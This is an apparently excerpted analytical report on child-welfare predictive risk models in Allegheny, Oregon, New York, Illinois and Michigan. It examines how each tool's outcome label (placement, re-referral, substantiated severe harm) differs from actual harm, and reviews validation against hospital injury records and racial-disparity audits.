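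The label does not appear to have changed since then. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (April 2024), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services writes that the versions after the first predicted only removal, still within two years of the referral. Fortune (2023) described the same label and reported that the county had updated the algorithm several times.

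Under Version 2, the software recommended closing a referral if the score was below 11 and every child was at least 12 years old. By April 2024, it recommended closure if the score was 12 or lower and every child was at least 7. The county had therefore begun relying on low placement scores for younger children, who are less able to seek help themselves.

### Oregon keeps both questions

Oregon introduced its Safety at Screening Tool in 2018, the year Allegheny stopped predicting re-referral. The state had modeled its tool on Allegheny's first version and kept two labels. Oregon DHS, the state's human services department, explains in a November 2019 report that it kept two labels in response to the selective labels problem.

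One model estimated the chance of removal within two years if the state investigated. The other estimated the chance that a child would be involved in a new investigation if the state did not investigate. This second label is narrower than Allegheny's re-referral because a later call counted only if a screener sent it to an investigator. It would have excluded many repeat calls that the agency considered trivial, but it also made the label depend on the screeners' judgment. Workers saw the two scores separately, each on a scale from 1 to 4, so they could tell which event each score predicted.

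In past data on 144,166 children, 3% would have received the top score for removal, and 55% of those children were removed. The top score for a future investigation would have gone to 4%, and 68% of those children were later investigated.

Oregon also tried to correct for race by setting different cutoffs for different racial and ethnic groups. The department used race openly because it saw little point in leaving it out of the model when other variables can stand in for it. It aimed to equalize across groups the false positive rate (the share of children without the predicted event whom the model rated high-risk) and the false negative rate (the share of children with the event whom it rated low-risk).

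The department compared every pair of groups on both rates and used the smallest ratio as its measure of fairness, with 1 meaning identical rates. After the correction, the removal model's fairness measure rose from 0.43 to 0.76, and its accuracy fell from 81% to 79%. One group's false positive rate fell from 34% to 27%, while the rates for the other three rose from 15–19% to 20–21%.

The gap narrowed from both directions. For Black children, the correction raised the false positive rate from 15% to 21% and lowered the false negative rate from 36% to 29%, so it flagged more of those who later entered placement but also more of those who did not.

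More fundamentally, Oregon measured all these errors against recorded removals, so the correction could not address label bias. In the earlier example of groups A and B, a model that predicted placement perfectly would have no errors by Oregon's measure, yet it would flag unharmed children in group B three times as often as those in group A.

Oregon used the tool for about four years. On May 19, 2022, deputy director Lacey Andersen told staff in an email that the agency would stop using it by the end of June, according to Willamette Week (2022). The announcement came a few weeks after the Associated Press reported on racial disparities in Allegheny's tool. Officials said the replacement would lead to better and more racially equitable decisions, according to 41NBC's *Oregon dropping AI tool used in child abuse cases*. An Associated Press story carried by PBS identified the replacement as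 Structured Decision Making, which many other agencies already used, and reported that Oregon had long been considering changing its investigations process. None of these statements is a finding that the labels or the fairness correction had failed.

### The same label for a voluntary program

In September 2020 Allegheny County launched Hello Baby, a program of voluntary support for families with newborns. A model scores families shortly after birth, unless they opt out, and the program offers those with the highest scores help from a social worker and a family engagement specialist. The county chose to start this early because in more than half of the cases in which a child died or nearly died of abuse or neglect, nobody had made a referral beforehand.

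The Hello Baby model in Allegheny County predicts placement before a child's third birthday. In *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County*, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and Benavides-Prado (2020) report that they also tried referrals, case openings, removal for physical abuse alone, and several time windows between one and five years. They chose placement because it separated high-risk from low-risk children most clearly, because it was plainly something the program should prevent, and because a removal involves a court and so is partly independent of the agency.

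The first reason concerns only how well a model predicts the label. The third has some merit, but the court is an imperfect outside check because the judge rules on cases the agency brings, using evidence its staff gathered.

Of the 52,520 children born in the county between 2012 and 2015, 952 entered placement by age three, or about 18 in 1,000. The developers excluded children who died during the follow-up period from the data they used to fit the model. This avoided counting a child who died in infancy as safe at home, but it also meant the model could not learn from any death caused by maltreatment.

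Hello Baby's model closely resembles the unnamed one in Dinh's dissertation, which also used 459 candidate variables, births from 2012 to 2015 and placement by age three. Dinh was on the Hello Baby project team. If the two models are the same, Dinh's finding that placement is a better proxy for maltreatment among white children than among Black children applies to Hello Baby.

Errors are less serious here than at the hotline. A family that the model wrongly rates as high-risk gets an offer of help that it can refuse, and the main harm is that another family may miss out. The first family still faces some risk, because the program's workers must report any abuse or neglect they see.

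### Labels closer to severe harm

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) chose to predict "severe harm," a label that sounds much closer to what agencies fear most. After the deaths of two children, ACS developed two models with help from academics at New York University and the City University of New York, according to Just Tech, a Social Science Research Council publication. It launched the severe-harm model in 2018.

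The city runs this model on families already under investigation, not at the hotline, to choose cases for a second review by senior specialists. They can review only 200 or 300 cases a month, according to The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025). A review may lead to further interviews, referrals to services or consultation with the agency's lawyers. The agency does not tell families, their lawyers or caseworkers that the algorithm flagged the case, and it has not studied whether the reviews affect what happens to the children.

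*Using Predictive Analytics to Inform Child Welfare Preventive Services* (Weiner and Chor, 2019), a set of slides that draws on work with ACS staff, defines "severe harm" as at least one new allegation of severe harm that an investigator substantiates within two years of the start of the current investigation. The team built and tested the model on data covering about 200,000 children, of whom 5.7%, or more than 11,000, had this outcome. With that many children, the category is probably much wider than deaths and life-threatening injuries.

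The label ignores minor allegations, which reduces the problems Allegheny had with custody disputes and repeat calls. But it still depends on somebody making an allegation and an investigator confirming it. Keddell's objection therefore applies here too, though perhaps less strongly, since workers are more likely to agree about a broken arm than about emotional abuse.

The slides also show how a fairly rare label makes a model's flags less accurate. At one possible cutoff, the model would flag half of the children who later had a severe-harm finding and 12% of those who did not. Out of 1,000 children, 57 would have the finding, and the model would flag about 29 of them. It would also flag about 113 of the other 943, so only one flag in five would be correct.

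If the event were as rare as the injury label in New Zealand, at 1 child in 1,000, the same two rates would produce about 240 flags for every correct one. The model would distinguish the two groups of children just as well, but the group without the event would be so large that false flags would far outnumber correct ones. According to the city's internal audit, reported by The Markup, even the predictions about its chosen cases "are more likely to be incorrect than correct."

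Rare outcomes are also harder to model. With 21 cases, as in Allegheny, developers cannot reliably tell a real pattern from a coincidence, especially with hundreds of variables to choose from. They would also have too few cases left to test the model. A broader label solves both problems by adding less serious events, but each addition moves the label further from the harm the agency most wants to prevent.

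The Illinois Department of Children and Family Services had a public failure with Rapid Safety Feedback, a tool for predicting rare events. The nonprofit Eckerd Connects had developed it in Florida with a for-profit partner, Mindshare Technology. The Chronicle of Social Change described its purpose as identifying the reported children most at risk of serious harm or death. The tool scored children after a hotline allegation and estimated their risk over the next two years, according to Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017).

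The Chicago Tribune found that the tool had given 4,100 children a 90% probability of death or serious injury and 369 children a 100% probability, Gizmodo reported. The tool did not flag two children under two, Itachi Boyle and Semaj Crosby, who died after multiple allegations of abuse. In December 2017 the department's director, Beverly Walker, ended the $366,000 program, saying it "didn't seem to be predicting much," according to The Washington Times (2017).

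Eckerd Connects replied that the 4,100 children were less than 3% of the more than 150,000 cases it had analyzed over two years. That answer is reasonable only if the score was a ranking, because some children must always be in the top 3%. If the score was a probability, a 90% risk for 4,100 children would imply about 3,700 deaths or serious injuries. The nonprofit later said it regretted using language that suggested it could predict the probability of harm, according to WGIL's *Illinois child welfare to end use of predictive program*.

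The two deaths do not show whether the tool worked, because any cutoff that flags a small share of children will miss some who die. A fair test would compare death and injury rates among flagged and unflagged children. Poor records may also have contributed, since a model cannot use a family's history if the agency has deleted it or filed it under another name. The Washington Times reported that when Walker ended the program, the department was trying to improve how it linked investigations and was considering legislation to let it keep past unproven allegations.

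### The labels compared

| Tool and place | Years | Label | Time window | Stated reason | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn model, New Zealand | Studied 2012–2014 | Substantiation | By age two | A workable proxy for maltreatment; injuries were too rare | Scoring at birth put aside by 2016 |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Version 1, Pennsylvania | August 2016–November 2018 | Placement if screened in; re-referral if screened out | Two years | Each reflects one side of the screening decision | Replaced |
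| Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Version 2 and later | Since December 2018 | Placement | Two years | Closer to serious abuse and neglect | In use; label unchanged as of April 2024 |
| Severe-harm model, New York City | Since 2018 | Substantiated allegation of severe harm | Two years | To select high-risk investigations for review | In use in 2026 |
| Rapid Safety Feedback, Illinois | Until December 2017 | Serious injury or death, according to press reports | Two years | To find the children in greatest danger | Abandoned |
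| Safety at Screening Tool, Oregon | 2018–June 2022 | Removal if investigated; new investigation if screened out | Two years | To deal with selective labels | Withdrawn |
| Hello Baby, Allegheny County | Since September 2020 | Placement | By age three | Separated risk best; worth preventing; involves a court | In use as of September 2020 |

Defector, a news and culture site, reported in 2026 that New York's model is now one of six algorithms at ACS. Another predicts which families are likely to become homeless, so that the agency can decide who gets one of its 100 housing vouchers.

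### How "removal" becomes "harm"

Allegheny County's descriptions of its label have become looser over time. In 2019, Vaithianathan and colleagues wrote that Version 2 predicted safety issues serious enough to lead to a court-ordered placement. That wording implies that a removal reflects a real danger, but it names the recorded event. The county's April 2024 paper uses almost the same definition. The county Department of Human Services' current web page, quoted earlier, instead refers to harm, and its explanation of how the tool works does not mention placement.

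It would be more accurate to say that the tool ranks children by their estimated chance of removal from home within two years if the county investigates. The county could point out that children with high scores also have more hospital visits for injuries, a comparison that a later section examines, but that link does not make the score an estimate of injury risk.

The difference matters most when a score is low. A score of 3 means that, in the past, few children with similar records entered placement, but a parent, reporter or new screener who reads the web page could take it to mean that the child is probably safe. Keddell warned in 2016 that practitioners tend to treat statistical scores as solid knowledge, especially when they cannot see the variables behind them.

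New York has a similar problem because its agency calls a substantiated allegation "severe harm," a term readers can easily take to mean the injury itself. The Markup, in an otherwise critical article, described the agency's tool as scoring the chance that a child will be severely injured at home.

### What advocates advised in 2026

The federal government began promoting these models more actively in 2026. In March, the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the part of the US health department that oversees child welfare, published *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, an issue brief on how predictive risk models could improve child safety. The agency later announced that it had awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions to try them.

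In June the Foundation for Research on Equal Opportunity (FREOPP), a think tank, published *Recognize*, in which Brodsky (2026) argues for wider adoption of risk-scoring tools. Brodsky cites the tools in Allegheny, Los Angeles and several Colorado counties, which a later section covers, as evidence that the approach works. Brodsky also proposes four principles, none of which addresses the choice of outcome to predict: agencies should put safety first, use models to support human decisions, keep old referral data, and accept independent oversight.

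The *Predictive Risk Model FAQ* from the think tank FREOPP advises states to choose outcomes that happen often enough to measure reliably and that people regard as markers of future harm or involvement with the system, such as future maltreatment, repeat reports and foster care entry. It also advises states to test several outcomes and then check the model against events it was not trained to predict, such as serious injuries or deaths.

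This advice is sound but incomplete, and it resembles what the New Zealand and Hello Baby teams did. The sheet treats harm and involvement with the system as interchangeable targets, but the main difficulty is that they can differ. It also recommends predicting repeat reports without mentioning that Allegheny, the longest-running American example, had stopped doing so more than seven years earlier.

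## Tests of the scores against injuries and other signs of harm

External validation tests whether a model trained to predict placement also detects danger to children. Developers compare the model's scores with data the agency did not create, such as hospital records or death certificates. If high-scoring children have more injuries in those records, the model has probably learned something about danger at home.

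Allegheny County was a good place to try this because most children there use the same hospital, UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. Vaithianathan and colleagues matched the hospital's records with the county's referrals, first for Version 1 of the screening tool and then, in an April 2019 report, for Version 2. The hospital's records cover children from families of all incomes, whereas records from Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, would have covered only poorer children. The New Zealand Herald described the link between the two sets of records as a one-off, so the county cannot simply rerun the test whenever it updates the tool.

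### Matching scores with injuries

A child can have several referrals, each with its own score, so the developers had to decide which score to compare with an injury. They tried four ways of choosing. Suppose a girl had three referrals, with scores of 8, 19 and 12, and broke her arm between the first and second referrals.

1. Highest score, injury at any time: the broken arm counts against her 19, although the injury came first.
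2. Random score, injury at any time: the software picks one of her three scores, and the broken arm counts against it.
3. Highest score before the injury: the broken arm counts against her 8.
4. Random score, later injuries only: the broken arm counts only if the software happens to pick the 8.

The first two methods can make the model look more accurate than it is. A doctor who suspects abuse may make the referral, and the injury then contributes to the score that is supposed to predict it. The last two methods count only injuries that came after the score. With all four methods, children with higher scores had more visits for injuries of any kind, for injuries classified as abusive, and for suicide or self-harm.

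The developers then compared referrals that Version 2 would flag as high-risk (a score above 17, with a child aged 16 or younger) with all other referrals, and they report the results as odds ratios. The odds of a hospital visit are the chance that a child has one divided by the chance that the child does not. The odds ratio is the odds for flagged children divided by the odds for the rest. A ratio of 1 would mean that flagged children were as likely as the rest to have a later visit.

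| Odds ratios for later visits | Any injury | Abusive injury | Suicide or self-harm | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All children | 1.73 (1.67–1.80) | 1.46 (1.34–1.59) | 1.71 (1.48–1.97) | 1.23 (0.95–1.61) |
| Black children | 1.41 (1.35–1.48) | 1.23 (1.10–1.37) | 1.30 (1.05–1.60) | 0.90 (0.61–1.32) |
| Non-Black children | 1.89 (1.79–2.00) | 1.60 (1.41–1.83) | 2.23 (1.83–2.72) | 1.68 (1.16–2.43) |

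The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. These may be too narrow, because the 82,211 records cover only 46,507 children, and a child with four referrals counts four times.

The flag is clearly but modestly associated with injuries. With an odds ratio of 1.73, if 5% of unflagged children later had an injury visit, about 8% of flagged children would. The association is weaker for abusive injuries than for injuries in general, whereas one would expect it to be stronger if the score specifically detected abuse. The table does not support the word "only" in the developers' conclusion that the tool was identifying children at risk of "abuse-related injuries only."

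### A weaker link for Black children

A high-risk flag is less predictive of later injuries for Black children than for non-Black children. The confidence intervals for the two groups do not overlap for either kind of injury. Dinh similarly found that, in the model that scores newborns, the risk of placement was less closely linked to violent and accidental deaths among Black children.

Label bias could produce this gap by leading the tool to flag more Black children who are not in danger, but there are other possible causes. Version 2 is slightly less accurate for Black children even at predicting placement, with an AUC of 74% compared with 77% for other children. Injuries outside the home may also contribute. In *Racial and ethnic differences in pediatric unintentional injuries requiring hospitalization*, Jeffries, Puls and Hall found that children from racial and ethnic minorities were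 more likely to need hospital treatment for accidental injuries, and pointed to their surroundings as a likely reason. If children on a dangerous street get hurt at similar rates whether or not the tool flagged them, the odds ratio moves closer to 1.

Nor do the ratios show whether Black children's scores are too high or too low. Suppose that 5% of unflagged non-Black children have a later injury visit. With an odds ratio of 1.89, so do about 9% of the flagged ones. If the unflagged rate for Black children is also 5%, a ratio of 1.41 puts their flagged rate at about 7%, which suggests that the tool is flagging some of them too readily. But if the unflagged rate for Black children is 6.6%, the flagged rate is about 9% in both groups. In that case the flag means the same thing for everyone, and the tool is missing danger among the Black children it does not flag. (The unflagged rates are invented.)

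### Cancer as a comparison

The developers included cancer as a placebo test. Poor care at home does not cause childhood cancer, so a score that measures danger at home should be unrelated to hospital visits for cancer. If high-scoring children had more of these visits, the score's link with injuries might also come from something other than danger at home, such as which families use the hospital or how easily the software matches their records.

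For all children, the odds ratio for cancer was 1.23, and its confidence interval included 1. The developers reported no strong correlation. For non-Black children, however, the ratio was 1.68, slightly higher than their ratio for abusive injury, and the interval excluded 1.

This could be chance, because childhood cancer is rare and a few sick children with several referrals each could change the figure considerably. But if the cause is hospital use or record matching, it has probably also inflated the injury ratios for non-Black children, and therefore the racial gap. Dividing each group's injury ratio by its cancer ratio, as a crude correction, gives about 1.1 for non-Black children and 1.6 for Black children, which reverses the gap. The cancer figures are too uncertain to support that calculation, but they make the racial gap less reliable than its narrow confidence intervals suggest.

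### The 2020 study

In 2020, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues published a further analysis of the hospital data in *JAMA Pediatrics*, titled *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*. They studied 47,305 children referred between April 2010 and May 2016, and compared the 5% with the highest scores to the 50% with the lowest.

The rate of injury visits was 14.5 per 1,000 children in the top group and 4.9 in the bottom group. The rates were 2.0 and 0.2 for abusive injuries, and 1.0 and 0.1 for suicide and self-harm. The scores were not associated with cancer in the full sample.

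Much of the contrast between the tenfold difference in abusive injuries and the odds ratio of 1.46 probably comes from the choice of groups. This study leaves out the 45% of children in the middle, while the 2019 analysis compared about a quarter of referrals with all the rest. Still, this study is better evidence for the tool than the 2019 table because the link is now stronger for abusive injuries than for injuries in general, as it should be if the score reflects danger from caregivers.

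At these rates, children in the bottom group would have about as many visits for abusive injury in total as children in the top group, because the bottom group is ten times as large. Of every 1,000 high-scoring children, 998 would have no such visit.

The tool was not yet in use, but the county's ordinary decisions could still have affected these injuries. Investigation or placement may have protected some high-scoring children, which would make the score look less predictive than it was. Foster parents may also have taken children to the hospital more readily, which would make it look more predictive.

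### What hospital records leave out

Hospital visits are also a proxy, and they are a poor measure of neglect. The referrals that Allegheny's screeners decide on mainly concern neglect, and a child who is hungry or left alone may never be injured. Among Medicaid-enrolled infants diagnosed with maltreatment, 70% had no earlier injury on record, according to *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants*.

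Most injuries are unrelated to maltreatment, so a measure of "any injury" must consist largely of ordinary accidents. *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury* (Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert, 2012) examined 260,294 hospital admissions of children under five in England for fractures and for head or neck injuries. Only 3.2% had a code related to maltreatment, though the true share may be higher because doctors miss cases.

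Abuse codes are more specific, but they depend on a clinician's judgment. A December 2024 study led by Fereshteh Salimi-Jazi of Stanford found that clinicians were more likely to flag Black children's injuries as possible abuse, according to the medical news site MDedge. If some of those suspicions are wrong, they would weaken the measured link between scores and abuse for Black children, even if the scores were equally good for both groups. They would not explain the gap measured using injuries of any kind.

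Hospital staff also report to child protection agencies. A doctor who diagnoses abuse may make the referral that leads to the investigation and the placement, so the hospital's records are only partly independent of the label.

### Deaths and near-deaths

Death certificates leave less room for judgment, but deaths are rare. In their 2019 report, Vaithianathan and colleagues looked at children who died or nearly died more than 50 days after a referral, in cases serious enough for a formal state review. Each extra point on the 1-to-20 scale was associated with about 0.074 more such children per 1,000. If that increase is constant across the scale, there would be about 1.4 more such children per 1,000 at a score of 20 than at a score of 1.

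The developers ran the same test on three models they had rejected. One was an ordinary logistic regression that was much worse at predicting placement, with an AUC of 64%. Its figure was 0.061 per 1,000, statistically indistinguishable from Version 2's. Either there were too few deaths to reveal a difference, or getting better at predicting placement had done little to improve predictions of severe harm.

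The most detailed test of scores against deaths comes from Hello Baby, the county's voluntary program for families with newborns. In *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025) checked the program's model against several events it was not trained to predict. Children in the top 5% of scores were 5.5 times as likely as the rest to die or nearly die from violence, an accident or maltreatment by age three (confidence interval 3.4 to 9.0). The county pays two of the paper's authors for continuing work.

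The paper's figures imply about 93 deaths and near-deaths among the 52,520 children, 21 in the top 5% and 72 outside it. The top 5% therefore contained about 23% of these cases. In the held-back test data, it contained 54% of the children who entered placement. The model identifies children at higher risk of severe harm, but it is much better at identifying those the county will remove from home.

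Some of the link may be circular. A baby who survives a near-fatal assault is very likely to enter placement, so the same event can count in both the label and the check. The developers also calculated the ratio of 5.5 for all the births in their data, including those they had used to fit the model. The paper's abstract calls the outcome events "maltreatment-related," but the definition includes drownings and other preventable deaths. The ratio for deaths from any cause was 3.5, so the score may partly detect poor health or hardship in general.

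The developers tested one simple version of that explanation. They selected a similar number of families by Medicaid enrollment alone, and then by whether the mother was 19 or younger. The ratios for deaths and near-deaths fell to between 2.8 and 3.3, so the score captures something beyond a crude measure of poverty. The paper does not give results by race, so it cannot show whether the model is equally good at identifying Black and white children in danger.

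Official counts of maltreatment deaths are a less stable measure. The national total fell from 1,979 in fiscal year 2023 to 1,773 in 2024, but Child Welfare Monitor found that the combined drop in five states was larger than the national decline, and that those states explained their drops by factors other than the number of children who died. The count in Texas alone fell from 187 to 107.

An executive summary published by the think tank FREOPP in June 2026 associates Allegheny's tool with a 23% reduction in deaths and near-deaths, but a PDF of the same paper, by Brodsky, attributes that figure to Los Angeles County. Even a correct figure would only describe what happened after an agency adopted a tool. It would not validate the scores, because it would not show whether the children with high scores are the ones in danger. A randomized trial in Colorado has the same limit, since it used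 hospital records to measure what happened after adoption.

### What would have happened at home

None of these comparisons shows what would have happened to the children who entered placement if they had stayed at home. Baron, Doyle and colleagues, in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (2023), found a way to estimate this for Michigan. *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in August 2024.

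The method depends on cases reaching screeners and investigators by chance. Michigan's hotline sends each call to the screener who has been waiting longest, and local offices assign most cases to investigators in rotation. Investigators in the same area therefore get similar cases, but some remove children more often than others.

Imagine an investigator who never removes anyone. All the children on that caseload stay at home, where researchers can see what happens to them. Since chance determined which cases the investigator received, the results should also hold for other investigators' cases. Real investigators only come close to this, so the researchers took the following steps, separately for Black and white children:

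1. For each investigator, calculate the share of children removed, and the share of the remaining children who had another investigation within six months.
2. Fit a line through these points and extend it to a removal rate of zero. This gives the share of all children who would have had another investigation if every child had stayed at home.
3. Subtract the children who did stay at home and had another investigation. The remainder are children who entered placement but would otherwise have had one.

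The team applied this to 244,576 investigations by 814 investigators between 2008 and 2019.

| Investigated children in Michigan | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Would have another investigation within six months if left at home | 15.5% | 17.5% |
| Placement rate among these children | 13.4% | 7.6% |
| Placement rate among the other children | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Placement rate overall | 4.2% | 3.0% |

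White children had a slightly higher estimated risk at home, yet Black children entered placement more often. This is an unwarranted disparity, a difference in treatment between groups that face the same risk. After adding a similar analysis of hotline screeners, Baron and colleagues estimated that a call about a Black child was 1.1 percentage points more likely to end in placement than a call about a white child with the same potential for future maltreatment. That gap is 55% of the overall placement rate, which is 2% of calls. Screeners accounted for 13% to 19% of the gap and investigators for the rest.

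A perfectly accurate placement model trained on these investigated children would have rated the average Black child as 1.4 times as risky as the average white child, although the estimated risk at home was lower for Black children. These figures are empirical estimates of the label error in the earlier formula.

The error mostly affects children at risk. Of every 1,000 Black children investigated, 155 were at risk. If investigators had removed Black children at the same rates as white children, they would have removed about 9 fewer of those 155 and 7 fewer of the other 845, though the gap behind the second figure may be due to chance. A model trained on these decisions would give some at-risk white children scores that are too low, and might give some Black children who are not at risk scores that are too high.

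Baron and colleagues focus on white children at high risk, arguing that the state may be removing too few of them, because earlier research in Michigan found that foster care improved safety and schooling for children whose cases could have gone either way. That conclusion depends on the quality of foster care, which varies from place to place. Whatever that quality, a placement model would still have a problem because its label would mean different things for the two groups.

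The label also depended on the investigator's race. Among children at risk, white investigators removed Black children at a rate 8.4 percentage points higher than the rate for white children, while Black investigators removed Black children at a rate 5.7 points lower. Most of Michigan's investigators are white.

The weakest part of the study is its measure of maltreatment, which is whether a child is investigated again. That depends on callers and screeners, so the measure has some of the same faults as re-referral. Baron and colleagues argue that if callers report Black families too readily, the true disparity is larger than their estimate, because some of the Black children counted as at risk in the study are safe. Their results were similar when they used substantiation or later placement instead, but those are agency decisions too.

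The extrapolation has a limited effect on the estimate because so few children enter placement. When the researchers assumed that all of these children, or none of them, would have had another investigation at home, the gap among investigated children was still between 1.2 and 2.1 percentage points, compared with a main estimate of 1.7. The method also assumes that investigators affect later maltreatment only by removing children, although some might also help or frighten parents. The gap persisted when the researchers allowed for large effects from the services that investigators recommend, because few families use those services.

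Two follow-up papers by Baron, Doyle and colleagues suggest that the problem is substantial and extends beyond Michigan. *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* (2024) found a gap in the same direction in national data. *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* reports that investigators record the wrong race for 8–9% of Black and white children, which hides about 24% of the disparity in placement decisions.

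In Allegheny, Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom built the tool, applied the same approach to screening decisions made before the tool came into use. They estimated that screeners were 8.8 to 10.5 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral about a Black child than one about a white child with the same potential for future maltreatment. Decisions like these determined which records the developers could use to train Version 2.

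The Michigan estimates do not fully agree with the Pittsburgh hospital data. In Michigan, placement was 4.6 times as common among Black children at risk as among other Black children, while the ratio for white children was 3.6. This makes placement a somewhat better guide to risk among Black children, but the hospital data suggest the opposite. The studies use different measures of harm, and the Michigan study tests placement itself while the Pittsburgh study tests a score that predicts placement. Injury rates at each score, separately for Black and white children, would help to show which pattern holds in Allegheny.

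## Audits of racial, poverty and disability disparities in the scores

Most audits have no outside check like Pittsburgh's hospital records. An auditor runs the model on past referrals and compares the scores with the placements or findings that followed for each group of children.

The simplest measure is the share of each group that the tool flags. Auditors also measure accuracy within each group, either by calculating a separate AUC or by checking calibration, which here means that children with the same score enter placement equally often whatever their group. They also compare the false positive rate among children who stay at home and the false negative rate among those who enter placement between groups, the two error rates that Oregon tried to equalize.

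### Why a tool can pass one test and fail another

Suppose that a tool either flags a child or does not, and that placement is more common in group C than in group D.

| Per 1,000 children (invented) | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Enter placement | 300 | 200 |
| Flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged and enter placement | 240 | 120 |
| Share of flagged children who enter placement | 60% | 60% |
| Share of unflagged children who enter placement | 10% | 10% |
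| False positive rate | 23% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 40% |

The tool is calibrated, since flagged children in both groups have a 60% chance of placement. Yet among children who will stay at home, those in group C are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group D. The agency could raise the cutoff for group C to reduce its false positives, but flagged children's chance of placement would then differ between the groups.

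The conflict is a matter of arithmetic. If p is the share of a group that enters placement, v is the share of flagged children who do, and FPR and FNR are the two error rates, then:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − FNR)

If flagged cases are equally likely to have the predicted outcome in two groups, but the outcome is more common overall in one group, the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate unless every flag is correct. People may therefore disagree about whether such a tool is fair even when they are looking at the same results.

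All of these measures treat placement as a correct record of which children were in danger. Suppose that 100 of the 300 placements in group C involved children who were in no danger, and that the tool flagged 80 of them. Suppose also that every other placement was justified and every child who stayed at home was safe. Then 20% of the children in each group were in danger. The audit counts those 80 flags as correct, but only 40% of the flagged children in group C were in danger, compared with 60% in group D. The tool flagged 30% of the safe children in group C and 10% of those in group D, and it still passes the calibration check.

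A gap between groups can reflect a real difference in danger, or it can come from the way the tool works. If the gap shrinks when the agency changes only a cutoff or display rule, or when an auditor refits the model without some input, then that rule or input was contributing to it. A gap caused by the label can remain after both changes, so an auditor needs outside evidence to detect it, such as the injury records in Pittsburgh or the estimates from Michigan.

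### The 2018 audit of Allegheny's first version

In *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (2018), Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues audited the placement model in Version 1 of the Allegheny tool. Several of them had built the model. Errors in the original testing had made it look more accurate than it was, so they made a close copy and ran it on 14,417 records of screened-in referrals that they had not used to fit it.

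Among children who scored 20, 50% of Black children and 30% of white children entered placement. A white child who scored 20 had about the same chance of placement as a Black child who scored 18. Judged against placement, the outcome it was trained to predict, the model overstated the risk to high-scoring white children relative to high-scoring Black children. The team also tested a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its scores were better calibrated at the bottom of the scale but showed a similar problem at the top.

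When the top quarter of scores was flagged, the copy's false positive rate was considerably higher for mixed-race children than for others. Chouldechova and colleagues warned that this could make mixed-race families seem over-investigated, but added that an investigation may be justified even if no placement follows. They reported in a footnote that similar analyses by poverty status and sex gave no strong indication of bias.

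The team considered recalibrating the scores within each racial group, which would have raised the scores of high-scoring Black children relative to those of white children. That would be right if placement, the label, indicated the same risk in both groups. But Baron and colleagues estimated that Michigan's investigators removed Black children more often than white children at the same risk. If Allegheny's did too, recalibration would build that difference into the scores. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledged more generally that differences in reporting, screening and investigation could make the label a better indicator of maltreatment in some groups than in others.

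The direction of the error can differ between tools. In the model for newborns that Dinh studied, white children with the top score entered placement more often.

### One score for the whole household

In 2023 Marissa Gerchick and colleagues analyzed a later version of the tool in *The Devil is in the Details*, a report from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organization and critic of the child welfare system. The county gave the team records of referrals from 2010 to 2014, three months of live data from early 2021, and the weights in use in July 2021. The team calls the model with those weights Version 2.1.

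Gerchick and colleagues examined the rule that gives a household the score of its highest-scoring child. In their example, a caller reports concerns about a five-year-old who scores 5, but the screener sees a high-risk label because a fifteen-year-old sibling scores 18.

When the team gave each child a separate score, Black and non-Black children were about equally common at most points on the scale, except at 1 and 20. Under the household rule, the tool would have labeled 33% of Black households high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. Following the county's practice, the team counted a household as Black if its records listed at least one person on the referral as Black. Differences in the number of children did not explain the gap, because Black households also had higher scores than other households of the same size.

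Taking the maximum of siblings' scores can magnify a small difference between groups. Suppose that each child has a 20% chance of a high score in one group and a 15% chance in another, and that siblings' scores are unrelated. In families with three children, the chance that at least one child scores high is 49% in the first group and 39% in the second, so a gap of 5 percentage points becomes one of 10. Real siblings' scores are related, which would weaken the effect.

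The household rule also makes the developers' accuracy figures harder to apply. The developers had tested the model one child at a time, and it often did best that way. When Gerchick and colleagues tested it in ways closer to how screeners see it, they sometimes found a lower AUC, more false positives and wider racial gaps. They also calculated a cross-group AUC, which compares children from one group who enter placement with children from another who stay at home. The model did significantly worse for Black people on that measure.

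This part of the disparity comes from a display rule, so the county could reduce it without changing the model. But county staff must assess every child on a referral, and the developers called the choice of which child to list as the victim "somewhat arbitrary." A tool that showed only the five-year-old's score would leave out a sibling who might be in more danger. Showing every child's score would avoid both problems, but it would give a busy screener more to read.

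### Jail and probation records

Gerchick and colleagues then examined the inputs, some of which record whether anyone in the household has ever had contact with a public system, regardless of when it happened or how it ended. A night in the county jail counts even if no conviction followed, and a parent can do nothing to remove it.

| Share of households with the record, 2010–2014 referrals | Black | Other |
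|---|---|---|
| Anyone ever in juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| Anyone ever in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Anyone ever eligible for certain public benefits | 97% | 80% |

Version 2.1 did not use some of the benefits data that Version 1 had used. The developers had dropped those data because the format changed, not because they objected to using them.

Gerchick and colleagues refitted the model without the juvenile probation data, and its AUC fell from 73.9% to 73.7%. Leaving out all the "ever in" variables had the same effect. Without the probation data, the share of households with a probation record that the tool labeled high-risk fell by more than 10%. They conclude that the county's use of these records is a policy choice, since the model would have been almost as accurate without them.

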